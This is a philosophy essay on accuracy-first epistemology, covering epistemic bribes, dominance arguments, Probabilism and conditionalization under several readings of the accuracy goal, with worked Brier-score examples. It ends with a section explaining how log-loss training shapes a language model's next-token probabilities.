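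Konek and Levinstein compare versions of Emily who have different credences. Honest Emily has credence 1 that there is a child in front of her and 0.5 in each of the ten other children coming out. Denying Emily has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her and 1 in each of the others coming out. Both know their own credences, so both know the chances that the others will come out. The table gives the Brier penalties they should expect.

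| Credences | As a state, for honest Emily | As a state, for denying Emily | If Emily adopts them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in the child, 0.5 in each other | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 in the child, 1 in each other | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in all eleven | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Honest Emily should rate her own state best. The denial would reduce her penalty to 1 if she adopted it, but as a description of her present situation it has an expected penalty of 6, because it is wrong about the child she can see and has only an even chance of being right about each of the others.

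Denying Emily knows that all eleven children will be on the grass, so credence 1 in all eleven would be perfectly accurate in her world, and she should prefer that state to her own. Konek and Levinstein say that a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers another credal state to her own, or ought to, given her evidence. Denying Emily is therefore irrational, while honest Emily is not. But the account doesn't require denying Emily to adopt the state she should prefer, because it concerns "where or where not to be, not what to do". If she did adopt it, about half of the ten would stay in the summerhouse, and her expected penalty would be 5.

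Bob's chance of clearing the chasm always equals his credence that he will. So, on a strictly proper measure of accuracy, he rates his own credence best, whatever it is. If he is 50% confident, he expects a penalty of 0.25 for his own credence and 0.5 for certainty, although his penalty would be 0 if he became certain. Konek and Levinstein conclude that every credence is rational for him, including his doubt.

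The account also does better with Alice and her less sensitive boss. The goal reading favored a credence of 0.625 in promotion, even though Alice would then know that the chance was 0.6875. If she judges states instead, she should prefer 0.6875 to 0.625, so 0.625 is irrational. She would have no reason to switch only if her credence were 2/3, because the chance would then also be 2/3.

Some bosses leave Alice with no rational option. Suppose hers will certainly promote her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 0.5, and certainly won't if it is 0.5 or higher. Whatever credence she has, she should prefer the opposite extreme. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and compare it with a practical case. Betsy has two buttons that pay her amounts that depend on her preferences. If she prefers one button, it pays $50 and the other pays $100. If she is indifferent, the first pays $10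 and the second nothing. Whatever her preferences, she knows they don't match the payouts. Konek and Levinstein attribute the problem to the situation rather than the theory. This seems fair, since any theory on which Alice should match her credence to the known chance will also leave her with no rational option.

### Deference to Chance

The table contains a number that the unconditional formula can't produce. If Emily denies what she sees, she is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the ten others will come out. In that world her penalty would be 0, so she expects her credences to be perfectly accurate. This follows from strict propriety. If a person's expectations settled the matter, Emily could deny what she sees and find no fault with her credences.

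To avoid this, Konek and Levinstein distinguish a person's expectation from her best estimate. The two are usually equal, but they can differ when her credences give a state one expected penalty and she is certain that the chances, given her evidence, give it another. Under a principle they call Deference to Chance, she should then use the expected penalty given by the chances as her best estimate. Denying Emily has credence 0 in the child but knows that the chance is 1. Her best estimate of her own penalty should therefore be 1, and her best estimate of the penalty for credence 1 in all eleven should be 0.

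They support the principle with an argument Pettigrew gave for the Principal Principle, the norm that credences should match known chances. An estimate of a penalty can itself be more or less accurate. Every chance function possible given Emily's evidence gives the corrected estimates a better expected score than the estimates based on her own credences.

Konek and Levinstein admit an exception in a footnote. Someone like Emily might gain accuracy by having a wrong opinion about the chances themselves. Suppose Emily has excellent evidence that a coin is fair, but the children will all come out if she is certain that its chance of heads is 0.9. She makes herself certain of this and sets her credence in heads to 0.9 as well. Her credence now matches what she thinks the chance is, so deferring to that chance won't lead her to prefer another state. They reply that they never meant the principle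 to cover every case.

The exception matters because this bribe is no better than the original one. The obvious repair is to use the estimates that Emily's *evidence* supports, whatever she has persuaded herself to think about the chances. That would rule out both bribes, but it relies on a standard of evidence, which the accuracy-first programme was meant to derive from accuracy. Using the known chances as weights raised a similar problem in the trick coin case.

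### Is the view still consequentialist?

Konek and Levinstein call their theory "fully consequentialist" because the epistemic good completely determines what is epistemically right. The theory is consequentialist in that sense, but Wedgwood, in *Epistemic Teleology*, thinks the word is misleading for theories of this kind. A consequentialist derives the value of something from the value of its total consequences, whereas a belief can be correct in its own right. The relevant value is the one a belief instantiates, not the one it promotes. Wedgwood prefers "teleology", in Rawls's thin sense that the good is prior to the right.

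This kind of evaluation can be very narrow. Sylvan's *An Epistemic Non-Consequentialism* describes a chess player who can checkmate his opponent, but the defeat will make the opponent so determined that the opponent wins every later game. Checkmate is still the best chess move available. Similarly, honest Emily's state can be the best one for her even if another would lead to more accuracy.

Konek and Levinstein still want to say that epistemic norms are good means to accuracy. Carr objects that no one can say this about norms that sometimes require credences certain to be less accurate than others the person could have had. Konek and Levinstein reply with an example. A man could buy his partner socks for her birthday and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or he could pay attention to her and buy what she already wants. The first strategy may produce a better match, but only the second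 produces it in the right way, by fitting the present to the desire. Similarly, they say, epistemic norms are good means to achieving accuracy in the right way, by fitting credences to the world.

The analogy is persuasive about presents because we care about the partner and what she wants, not just about the match. Someone who cared *only* about the match would not object to the pill. So if accuracy counts only when it is achieved in the right way, something besides the amount of accuracy has to explain which way is right. Direction of fit is supposed to explain this, but it then becomes a basic part of the theory alongside accuracy.

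### When a credence makes itself true

Carr raises a different objection to an earlier version of the reply, from Joyce's 2013 talk. Joyce compared credences with choices in Newcomb's problem, where you can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside. But if someone offers them a pill before the prediction is made that will make them take only the closed box, it is rational for them to swallow it, even though the choice it leads to is irrational.

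Joyce's comparison works reasonably well for a self-frustrating credence. Suppose a yoga student will do a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5. Her Brier penalty is lowest if she adopts credence 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, since she then succeeds and her penalty is 0.25. But these credences violate the probability axioms, and 0.75 and 0.25 would have a lower penalty with either outcome held fixed. If she adopted 0.75 and 0.25, though, she would fail and her penalty would be 1.125. So we can praise the adoption of 0.5 and 0 and still criticise the state of having them.

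In Carr's main example, by contrast, the student's chance of success equals her credence, as Bob's does. If she becomes certain that she will succeed, her credences obey the axioms and are perfectly accurate, so nothing is wrong with her new state. Suppose that conditionalizing on what the teacher told her would have left her at 0.5. Then the only possible complaint is about how she became certain. But moving from 0.5 to 1 is exactly what she should do if accuracy is her goal. Separating the state from its adoption doesn't help, because both the praise and the complaint concern the adoption.

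Konek and Levinstein avoid this contradiction because they don't take the goal of accuracy to determine epistemic rationality, and they allow Bob to have any credence. They can therefore accept Carr's view that uncertainty is reasonable for the student. Carr supports this view by pointing out that what the teacher said is symmetrical between success and failure. The student might also have good evidence that she is the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. It would be odd if her evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure, but nothing in between.

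But if every credence is rational for the student, then nothing seems wrong with a sudden jump from 0.5 to 1. Konek and Levinstein might answer that while she was at 0.5, she rated 0.5 above certainty, so she had no epistemic reason to change. This criticism applies to the jump but not to the state she is in now. To explain why jumping was a mistake, they need a norm for *changing* credences in addition to their test for states.

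### Accuracy where nobody holds the credence

Honest Emily is certain of what her own credences are, so she believes her eyes in every world with a positive weight in her calculation. When she gives the denial an expected penalty of 6, she is therefore scoring credences that nobody has in those worlds. Carr asks what such a score could measure. We can assess how well an act turned out only in a world where someone performed it, and likewise we can assess a credal state only in a world where someone has it.

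The same problem arises for a yoga student who is unsure whether she will succeed. She knows that if she becomes certain of success, her penalty will be 0. When someone knows the value of a quantity, her expectation of it should equal that value, so the student's expected penalty for certainty should be 0. But the unconditional formula uses her present credence of 0.5 and gives certainty an expected penalty of 0.5. Carr concludes that this number can't be the expected inaccuracy of the student's credences, because she already knows what that inaccuracy would be.

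Carr suggests that the unconditional formula ranks credence functions as abstract objects. A function that assigns 1 to success exists in every possible world, like the number seven, whether or not anyone's confidence matches it, so we can always ask how far its values are from the truth. But then an accuracy-first epistemologist has to explain why people should care how close an abstract object is to the truth. Carr still thinks the formula is the right one to use, because it ignores the effects of belief, and rational belief fits the world rather than changing the world to fit it. But she denies that we can justify the formula by saying that belief aims at accuracy.

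Credences can be compared to maps. A visitor can ask which of two maps better fits a town, even if nobody has ever used either of them. If the council has promised to rebuild the streets to match whichever map she buys, she can still say which one fits the town as it is now. This makes sense of Emily's ranking, and Konek and Levinstein describe something similar when they appeal to a "pure observer" who sees no value in influencing what she studies. But the comparison supports Carr's suggestion as much as theirs, because the visitor is ranking the maps, and judging the person who uses one takes a further step.

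It also challenges the constitutive-norm reply about Mia's blindspot, that we assess a belief by the facts in the situation where someone holds it. Konek and Levinstein need the opposite, because they compare Emily's credences with alternatives she doesn't have, and they assess those alternatives by the facts as they are when she doesn't have them. Combining the two views therefore requires two notions of accuracy.

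The difference is stark for credences about one's own credences. Suppose a man is undecided about what credence in rain he will have tomorrow, and gives probability 0.5 to its being 0.8. He is considering how confident to be tomorrow that it is 0.8. Whatever his credence in rain turns out to be, he could be certain and correct about whether it is 0.8, for a penalty of 0. But under the unconditional formula, the expected penalty calculated with his present credences is 0.5 for certainty either way and only 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. So a credence of 0.5 has the lower expected penalty, even though it is sure to be less accurate than the correct certainty he could have.

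Konek and Levinstein avoid such cases by assuming that people can always tell what their credences are. That makes their examples easier to work with, but it is a strong assumption. Carr points out that psychology is an empirical subject, and that people can have misleading evidence about their own minds.

### Two projects

Perhaps accuracy-first epistemologists have been using one theory to do two jobs. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that epistemic decision theory and epistemology are as different as decision theory and ethics. Decision theory takes a person's desires and credences as given and works out what would best satisfy those desires. If it recommends that a serial killer kill, that doesn't refute it, because it isn't a theory of what is morally right. Similarly, epistemic decision theory works out what would best satisfy someone's desire for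 accuracy, while what she ought to believe is a question for epistemology.

Their version of Firth's scientist, Clara, would get more of what she epistemically wants by coming to believe in God. They accept this but deny that she therefore ought to believe. On this view, trade-off cases are no longer counterexamples, for the same reason that the serial killer case isn't one.

Accepting Blackwell and Drucker's view would require the accuracy-first programme to give up a lot, because they also reject its usual constraint on accuracy measures. They consider a requirement slightly weaker than strict propriety, that nobody whose credences obey the probability axioms should ever expect other credences to be *more* accurate than her own. Joyce had defended strict propriety by claiming that knowing the chances could make any probability function rational. They answer that some of these functions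 could never be rational. One assigns probability 1 to the claim that the chance of X is 1, and probability 0 to X itself. Since Abraham Lincoln's assassination is in the past, its chance is now 0 or 1, so knowing its chance could not justify a credence of 0.6 in it.

They also argue from cases in which someone corrects a mistake. Suppose a doctor should have credence 0.47 that a patient has a disease after a positive test, but a lapse of attention leaves her at 0.8. When she notices the lapse, it seems rational for her to move to 0.47. But given her credence of 0.8, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.16 if she stays there and about 0.27 if she moves.

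One reply is that noticing the lapse gives her new evidence on which she can conditionalize. Blackwell and Drucker answer that this works only if she already had suitable credences about what to think if she slipped, and she may never have considered that possibility. Still, the case seems to count less against the measure than against letting her present credences settle what she should believe. Denying Emily supports the same conclusion, since Emily also expects her own state to be the most accurate and yet ought to change her mind.

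Their remaining argument compares credences with intentions. It would be absurd to require a person's desires to make whatever she intends the best option, since we want to be able to criticise lazy and weak-willed people. But the analogy is imperfect. Her intentions are only options, and her credences and desires determine how good they are. When she assesses her credences, they are both one of the options and the weights she uses to judge the options, so it is less surprising that they rank highest.

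If Blackwell and Drucker are right, Clara can use accuracy to work out what would satisfy one of her desires, but not what her evidence supports. Konek and Levinstein also treat one of their two judgments as a matter of practical rationality. Unlike Blackwell and Drucker, they think the other judgment, which is also about accuracy, settles what is epistemically rational.

### Respecting accuracy

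Sylvan keeps accuracy as the fundamental epistemic value but denies that its value is fundamentally a reason to promote it. Consider the value of people. It requires us to treat existing people well, but it doesn't follow that we should have as many babies as possible. Similarly, the value of friendship forbids you to betray a friend, even if the betrayal would cause several new friendships to form. Sylvan thinks that accuracy also calls for respect in the first place, and he names the resulting view Epistemic Kantianism. (Littlejohn, in *The Right in the Good*, also denies that the fundamental epistemic good calls for promotion, but he thinks that this good is knowledge.)

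Respecting a value, in this sense, means giving it proper weight in deliberation. Sylvan distinguishes weak respect from strong respect. A person weakly respects accuracy if she does what is favoured by the reasons she believes she has, and does it for those reasons. She strongly respects accuracy if she does what is favoured by the reasons her evidence gives her, and does it for those reasons. Someone with misleading evidence can therefore respect accuracy and still have a false belief. The woman who reached an accurate credence by reading her tea leaves did not respect accuracy.

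On this view, Emily's denial is wrong because she treats her opinion about the child as a means of improving her other opinions, instead of forming it from what she sees. The yoga student who jumps to certainty also goes wrong, since nothing in her evidence favours success over failure. Sylvan can criticise the jump itself, which was not possible under the test for states. His view also explains why people have no general duty to acquire true beliefs about trivial matters, although they should take care that the opinions they do have are accurate.

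People respect accuracy by following the evidence, but this doesn't tell us whether a given body of evidence supports a credence of 0.6 or 0.7. The accuracy-first programme hoped to answer such questions with a measure of accuracy and a decision rule. Sylvan allows that the mathematics may provide a useful model of justified credence, but he denies that it fundamentally explains why a credence is justified.

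### From "better" to "ought"

Even a complete ranking of credal states wouldn't by itself establish which state a person ought to be in. A critic can rank sunsets by their beauty without implying that last night's ought to have been different. *From Teleology to Rationality's Insignificance (and Back)* (Sylvan 2012), an early draft of the ideas behind Epistemic Kantianism, distinguishes norms that ought to guide people from mere standards of appraisal. The evaluative reading starts with a standard of appraisal, so it needs such a norm to imply that Emily *ought* to believe her eyes.

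Wedgwood proposes deriving what rationality requires of a thinker from how rational her possible belief-systems are. On his account, "required" means necessary, and something is necessary if it holds in every possibility under consideration. The relevant possibilities are the worlds now available to the thinker in which her belief-system is at least as rational as in any other available world. Whatever is true in all of these worlds is rationally required of her.

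This is a plausible account of the word "required", but it needs a ranking of worlds, and what Emily is required to believe depends on which ranking we choose. If we rank her available worlds by the *actual* accuracy of her credences, the best are those where she has credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. She would then be required to be certain, one way or the other, about each child in the summerhouse. If we rank them by the accuracy she can expect from adopting each set of credences, she is required to deny what she sees. Only a ranking by how well her credences fit the world as her evidence presents it gives the right requirement. Berker rejects this approach altogether, because he doesn't think facts about what we ought to believe depend on the value of being in certain cognitive states.

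Anscombe's detective ought to correct her record because someone hired her to keep an accurate one, but nobody hired Emily to have accurate credences. Supporters of the constitutive-norm reading can say that being subject to the standard of accuracy is part of having credences at all, and Sylvan can say that we ought to respect the value of accuracy. Konek and Levinstein say that a person ought to prefer the state she has most reason to think accurate, but this doesn't yet show which credences she ought to have.

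Suppose denying Emily can keep revising her credences until the children decide. She starts with an expected penalty of 1. She sees that credence 1 in all eleven children would fit her situation better, so she adopts it, and her expected penalty rises to 5. She then sees that 0.5 would be a better credence in each of the ten, and becomes honest Emily, with an expected penalty of 2.5. At each step she moved to credences that she correctly judged to be more accurate than her own, yet she ends up less accurate than when she started. If accuracy is the only epistemic value, it is still unclear why she should have made these revisions.

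## Which arguments for rational credence survive on each reading?

Emily's revisions make her less accurate because each one changes what the children do. The dominance argument for Probabilism faces a similar problem. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in X and its negation have a lower penalty than 0.6 and 0.6 whether X is true or false. But if switching affects whether X is true, this doesn't show that a person would gain accuracy by switching.

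### Two senses of dominance

Carr points out that two different relations go by the name of dominance. Let *I*(*c*, *w*) be the penalty for credence function *c* in world *w*. Then *c* dominates *d* *across worlds* if

*I*(*c*, *w*) < *I*(*d*, *w*) for every world *w*.

This comparison covers worlds in which the person holds neither *c* nor *d*. Joyce's theorem is about this relation.

Decision theorists compare actions differently. Someone choosing between two jobs considers how she would fare in each if the economy grew and if it shrank. She doesn't consider how good the first job would be in a world where she took the second. To compare credences in this way, let a state *s* settle how the facts depend on the person's credences without settling which credences she has. Let *w*(*s*, *c*) be the world that results if *s* holds and she adopts *c*. Then *c* dominates *d* *in outcomes* if

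*I*(*c*, *w*(*s*, *c*)) < *I*(*d*, *w*(*s*, *d*)) for every state *s*.

Carr calls the two relations nonconsequentialist and consequentialist dominance. They coincide for credences about tomorrow's weather, because no one's credences affect the weather.

### Caie's case

Michael Caie showed in 2013 that the two relations can lead to different conclusions about Probabilism. He mostly uses self-referential propositions, but Carr has a simpler version in which a yoga student learns from her teacher that she will do a handstand if and only if her credence that she will is at most 0.5. Let H be the proposition that she will do the handstand.

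Let her credence in H be *h* and her credence in not-H be *n*. If *h* is at most 0.5, she succeeds, and her Brier penalty is (1 − *h*)² + *n*². This is lowest at *h* = 0.5 and *n* = 0, where it is 0.25. If *h* is above 0.5, she fails, and her penalty is *h*² + (1 − *n*)², which is more than 0.25 because *h*² alone is. So the most accurate credences she can have are 0.5 in H and 0 in not-H, which violate the probability axioms.

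If her credences obey the axioms, *n* equals 1 − *h*. Her penalty is then 2(1 − *h*)² when she succeeds and 2*h*² when she fails. Either way it is at least 0.5, which is twice the penalty for credences of 0.5 and 0. Those credences also do better under the log score, with a penalty of 0.69 against at least 1.39 for any pair that obeys the axioms.

| Credences in H and not-H | Penalty if H is true | Penalty if H is false | Penalty if she holds them |
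| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we compare credences across worlds, 0.75 and 0.25 dominate 0.5 and 0. But if we compare their outcomes, 0.5 and 0 dominate every other pair, because the teacher's information leaves only one possible state.

Caie concludes that rationality sometimes requires people to violate Probabilism. Carr thinks the case doesn't strongly support either violating Probabilism or obeying it, because the student has no attractive option. If she knows her own credences, she can work out whether she will succeed. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, for example, she knows she will succeed but is only half confident of it. Credences of 0.5 and 0 have much the same defect, even though they score better.

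### Carr's dilemma

The student whose chance of success equals her credence raises a problem for conditionalization. Suppose again that conditionalizing on what her teacher said leaves her at 0.5. With that credence, she would succeed in one possible state and fail in another. Her penalty, counting only her credence in H, is 0.25 in both states. Being certain of success would give her a penalty of 0 in both, as would being certain of failure. Both certainties therefore dominate 0.5 in outcomes, although nothing dominates it across worlds.

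Carr presents the result as a dilemma. An accuracy-first epistemologist can compare credences by their outcomes, as decision theorists compare actions. She can then say that rational people aim at accuracy, but she has to give up Probabilism and conditionalization in cases like these. Or she can compare credences across worlds and keep both norms. But then she can't say that people should obey the norms because this makes them more accurate, since the students know it sometimes makes them less accurate. Carr keeps the norms but says the rules behind them still need a justification.

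Joyce's own justification doesn't obviously help. He argued in *Accuracy and Coherence* that credences are irrational if they necessarily score poorly. Carr replies that this counts at least as strongly against credences that others dominate in outcomes, since whoever holds them is further from the truth than she could have been, whatever else is true.

On the goal reading, the dominance argument still supports Probabilism when credences have no influence on the facts, as with most opinions about the weather, history or distant stars. In these cases, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 does make a person more accurate. But the argument no longer shows that Probabilism holds without exception.

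### Strict propriety on the goal reading

The goal reading also puts strict propriety, one of the argument's premises, in doubt. If we compute expected penalties with the causal formula, no measure is strictly proper. The student with credence 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 if she stays there and 0 if she becomes certain of success. The log score ranks the two options the same way, as does any measure that gives a perfect score only to certainty that truths are true and falsehoods are false. Strict propriety has to hold for every credence function that obeys the axioms, so the student's case is enough to refute it.

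The evidential formula fails in a different way. If a person is certain of her present credences, she gives probability 0 to having any others, so the formula would require dividing by 0 to evaluate them. Carr concludes that strict propriety becomes trivial, because only the person's own credences have an expected accuracy. Strict propriety then can't exclude even the linear penalty.

A natural repair is to require strict propriety only where the truth doesn't depend on anyone's credences. The Brier and log scores meet this requirement. But Joyce wanted strict propriety because a good measure shouldn't lead people with plainly rational credences to prefer others. If 0.5 is a rational credence for the student, every measure leads her to prefer a different one. A defender of the goal reading therefore has to deny that 0.5 is rational, even though the teacher's information favours neither success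 nor failure.

### Certainty about one's own credences

The man who was undecided about his own credence in rain could have been certain and correct about it, whatever it turned out to be. If accuracy is the goal, people should therefore always be certain what their credences are. Carr calls such certainty "a free true belief".

The goal reading implausibly requires people to be certain of whatever their credences happen to be, even without evidence. A therapist might have good evidence that her patient is less confident in his marriage than he thinks he is. If she shows him the evidence, he should presumably become less sure of how confident he is.

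Comparing credences across worlds avoids this requirement, but it permits too much. A person can obey the axioms while having credence 1 that it will rain and credence 1 that she doesn't believe it will. On the unconditional formula, she expects these credences to be more accurate than any others, although anyone who knew her mind could see that the second is wrong. Her credences closely resemble the assertion "X, but I don't believe X", which was Joyce's own model of a self-undermining state.

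Blackwell and Drucker use similar credences against Joyce's argument for strict propriety. Facts about a woman's brain could make it very likely that it is raining and that her credence in rain is low. Joyce's argument requires that knowing the chances could make any probability function rational. If so, she could rationally be confident both that it is raining and that she has little confidence in rain. Blackwell and Drucker think nobody could rationally be in that state.

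Carr argues that anyone who defends dominance across worlds by appealing to logic must also prohibit people from doubting what their own credences are. The defence is that dominance rules out only credences that are worse in every logically possible world. But it is also a matter of logic that a person who doubts what her credences are is less accurate than she would be with the same credences and no doubt.

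### Pettigrew and Joyce

Pettigrew and Joyce both accept exceptions to Probabilism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew describes their 2018 papers with an example in which a mind reader controls whether X is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation, the mind reader makes X true. Otherwise, he makes X false if your credence in X is above 0.5, and true if it isn't. The credences 0.8 and 0.1 break the probability axioms but have an inaccuracy penalty of only 0.05, while every other pair has a penalty of at least 0.25.

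Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate the favoured pair, 0.8 and 0.1, across worlds. Their penalty is 0.045 rather than 0.05 if X is true, and 1.445 rather than 1.45 if X is false. But anyone who adopted them would have a penalty of 1.445, because X would then be false. According to Pettigrew, he and Joyce agree that 0.8 and 0.1 are the only credences that rationality doesn't exclude here. Both restrict the dominance argument to cases in which credences don't influence the facts.

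Pettigrew takes the goal side of Carr's dilemma. In *Making Things Right* (2018), he rejects Konek and Levinstein's defence of the evaluative reading and treats the judgment that Emily's denial is irrational as a mistake that philosophers should explain away. Carr's *A modesty proposal* (2019) also describes Pettigrew's later view as consequentialist. The mistake about Emily may arise because trusting our eyes nearly always makes us more accurate, so we come to treat a good rule of thumb as a basic norm. This would explain why people condemn Emily even if she is rational, but it wouldn't give them a reason to think that she is.

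Joyce also uses causal decision theory, but he adds a condition called ratifiability, which Richard Jeffrey had proposed for actions. It requires that, supposing a person will have certain credences, no others have a higher expected accuracy. He adds it because we use credences to make estimates and decisions. If Emily took the bribe, she would still want to act as if there were a child in front of her, so her credence of 0 would be a sham.

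The condition gives different results depending on what we hold fixed. Suppose Emily will deny what she sees, so all ten other children will come out. If we hold their positions fixed, credence 1 that each of the eleven children is outside is more accurate than the denial, so the denial is not ratifiable. If we instead let their positions vary with her credences, no other credences have a lower expected penalty, so the denial is ratifiable.

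The same reasoning applies to the mind reader's favoured pair. If X stays true, certainty in X is better than 0.8 and 0.1, so the pair isn't ratifiable. No credences are ratifiable if we hold the truth value fixed like this. The favoured pair is ratifiable only if we let the mind reader respond. So Joyce can reject Emily's denial and accept the favoured pair only if he can explain why we should hold the facts fixed in one case but not the other.

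His position also seems to have changed. In his 2013 talk, he suggested that the yoga student in Caie's case might do well to *adopt* credences of 0.5 and 0, even though the resulting state would be defective. But if 0.8 and 0.1 are rational credences for the mind reader's subject, the state of having them is acceptable.

To have ratifiable credences, a person must still be certain what those credences are. If someone is unsure what his credence in rain is, he would be more accurate if he had the same credence and were certain of it, so his uncertain state is never ratifiable. Yet someone can plainly have a credence of 0.8, and bet accordingly, without being certain that it is exactly 0.8.

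### People who can't compare outcomes

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie objects that the goal reading doesn't handle the central cases well. He isn't sure that epistemic bribes and violations of the axioms refute it, because a theory that does handle the central cases well can lead to surprising discoveries.

On his version of causal decision theory, adopting a credence has an expected accuracy for a person only if her opinions settle how accurate she would then be. A child might have opinions about rain but never have thought about credences. In some worlds where it rains, it would still have rained if she had been 70% confident, but in a few odd ones it wouldn't have. She can't rule out the odd ones because she lacks the concepts to consider them, so adopting a credence of 0.7 has no expected accuracy for her.

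Caie argues that in such cases the theory has to count every possible credal state as rational, or every one as irrational, or none as open to assessment. But if the child sees black clouds overhead and is confident that it will stay dry, she makes a mistake she would have avoided by expecting rain. The unconditional formula avoids the problem, since it requires only her credences about rain and a measure of accuracy.

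### What the evaluative reading keeps

Probabilism survives in Caie's case on the evaluative reading, but the norm offers the student little guidance because she has no rational option on Konek and Levinstein's test. Alice, whose boss promotes her only if her credence is below 0.5, is in the same position. Another pair of credences dominates 0.5 and 0 across worlds, which is a further reason that those credences are irrational.

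Following the test doesn't always mean following the evidence either. Carr describes a case in which the chance of H will be 0.79 if your credence in H is 0.79, and otherwise will be 0.5 higher or lower than your credence. She uses it against the proposal to measure how close credences are to the chances instead of the truth, because the evidence doesn't support H to degree 0.79. But 0.79 is also the only credence that passes Konek and Levinstein's test, since with any other credence you would know that the chance differed from it.

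Even on the evaluative reading, conditionalization needs Greaves and Wallace's further assumption that the propositions a person might learn exclude one another. Suppose that a clock hand is equally likely to point to 1, 2, 3 or 4, and that a woman who glances at it can rule out only the number farthest from the right one. If the hand points to 1 or 2, she learns that it isn't at 4. If she conditionalizes on this, she gives 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3, for a Brier penalty of 0.67. A plan to give 1/2 to each of 1 and 2 has a penalty of 0.5. The calculation for 3 and 4 is the same.

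The second plan does better because she learns "not 4" only when the hand is at 1 or 2. Miriam Schoenfield proved that, in general, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the proposition that one has learned E, not on E itself. Carr notes that this makes a person certain of what her evidence is, which excludes an ordinary kind of doubt. Carr traces the result to a difference in how Greaves and Wallace score credences and plans. They score credences even in worlds where the person doesn't hold them, but score plans only with the evidence she would actually have in each world. Carr proposes also scoring plans with evidence the person would not have in that world, which would allow the doubt but would need an interpretation.

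Carr offers two interpretations of comparisons across worlds and doesn't choose between them. One is her earlier suggestion that they rank abstract objects. The other builds on David Lewis's example of two gods who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is. Perhaps a person who compares credences across worlds ignores the fact that one of the believers is *her*. This would explain why the effects of her own credences don't count, but not why she should ignore such a relevant fact when she wants to be accurate.

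The constitutive-norm reading is compatible with all of these norms but doesn't establish them by itself. Wedgwood's account of rationality uses a rational probability function, which already obeys the probability axioms. The dominance argument would also require grading credences of 0.75 and 0.25 in a world where the student doesn't hold them, which the reply to the blindspot objection rules out.

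| Norm | Constitutive-norm reading | Goal reading | Evaluative reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilism | Unexplained without a further rule | Kept where truth doesn't depend on credence; lost in Caie's case | Kept, but the reason for comparing across worlds is disputed |
| Conditionalization | Unexplained without a further rule | Kept where truth doesn't depend on credence; lost for the student whose chance matches her credence | Kept for plans, if the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another |
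| Matching known chances | Unexplained without a further rule | Lost for Emily and for Alice with the less sensitive boss | Kept with the help of Deference to Chance |
| Permission to doubt what one's credences are | Kept | Lost | Kept |

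## What does training against an inaccuracy measure do to a network's outputs?

Accuracy-first epistemologists use scoring formulas to judge credences that someone already has. Engineers use the same formulas to train neural networks, where the penalty on a network's outputs determines how the training procedure changes the network.

A neural network computes its outputs from an input and its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of existing text. At each position, the network outputs probabilities for the next token and receives the log penalty for the token that actually follows. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.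 Developers use this log penalty as the loss for current large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

### One step of training

Suppose that the text so far is "The match ended in a", that only three tokens could follow, and that the one that does is "win".

| Next token | Probability before | Slope of the penalty | Probability after |
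| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| draw | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.479 |
| win | 0.300 | −0.7 | 0.324 |
| brawl | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.197 |

The penalty is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. To get its probabilities, the network computes a raw score for each token, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The slope of the penalty with respect to a token's raw score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. If the training procedure moves each raw score against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size, the probability of "win" rises to 0.324 and the penalty falls to 1.13. (Real training changes the weights, and the raw scores change as a result.)

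Training on one occurrence of "win" pushes its probability toward 1, but training on the same context followed by a different token pushes it down. If "win" follows the context 30% of the time, the average slope of the inaccuracy with respect to its raw score is its probability minus 0.3. The pushes cancel out when every token's probability equals its frequency in that context, as we would expect from a strictly proper measure.

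The average penalty also splits into two parts. If *f* is the true frequency of a token and *p* the probability that the network gives it, then, summing over tokens,

−Σ *f* ln *p* = −Σ *f* ln *f* + Σ *f* ln(*f*/*p*).

The first part is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is in that context. The second is the divergence of the outputs from the true frequencies, which is zero only when they match. For two possible tokens with true rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. An output of 0.5 for the first token adds a divergence of 0.08, and an output of 0.9 adds 0.15. The expected Brier penalty split the same way in the trade-off cases.

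Emily and Bob could reduce the unpredictable part because their credences influenced the facts. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the network's outputs can reduce only the divergence. The outputs also give no extra evidence about the next token to someone who knows the true frequencies. The unconditional, evidential and causal formulas therefore give the same expected penalties, which are lowest when the outputs match the true frequencies.

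### One output for two contexts

A network can't adjust each output separately, because the same weights help to produce all of them. Imagine a network so small that it has to give the same probability to a token in two different contexts. The token's true rate is 0.9 in the first context and 0.5 in the second, and the training text contains the first nine times as often. Under both the log score and the Brier score, the best single output is the overall rate,

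0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

This output is nearly right in the common context, where the mismatch adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty, but badly wrong in the rare one, where it adds 0.13. An output of 0.9 would still be worse overall, because it would add 0.016 on average instead of 0.0144. If the two contexts were equally common, the best output would be 0.7.

This resembles Imps, because greater accuracy about one matter makes up for inaccuracy about another. But Emily's denial makes the other children more predictable, while the network's output leaves both rates unchanged. The network compromises only because it has too few weights to tell the contexts apart. If it could, it would output 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, and be more accurate in both. Emily, however, gains accuracy by denying what she sees even though she already has a separate credence for each child.

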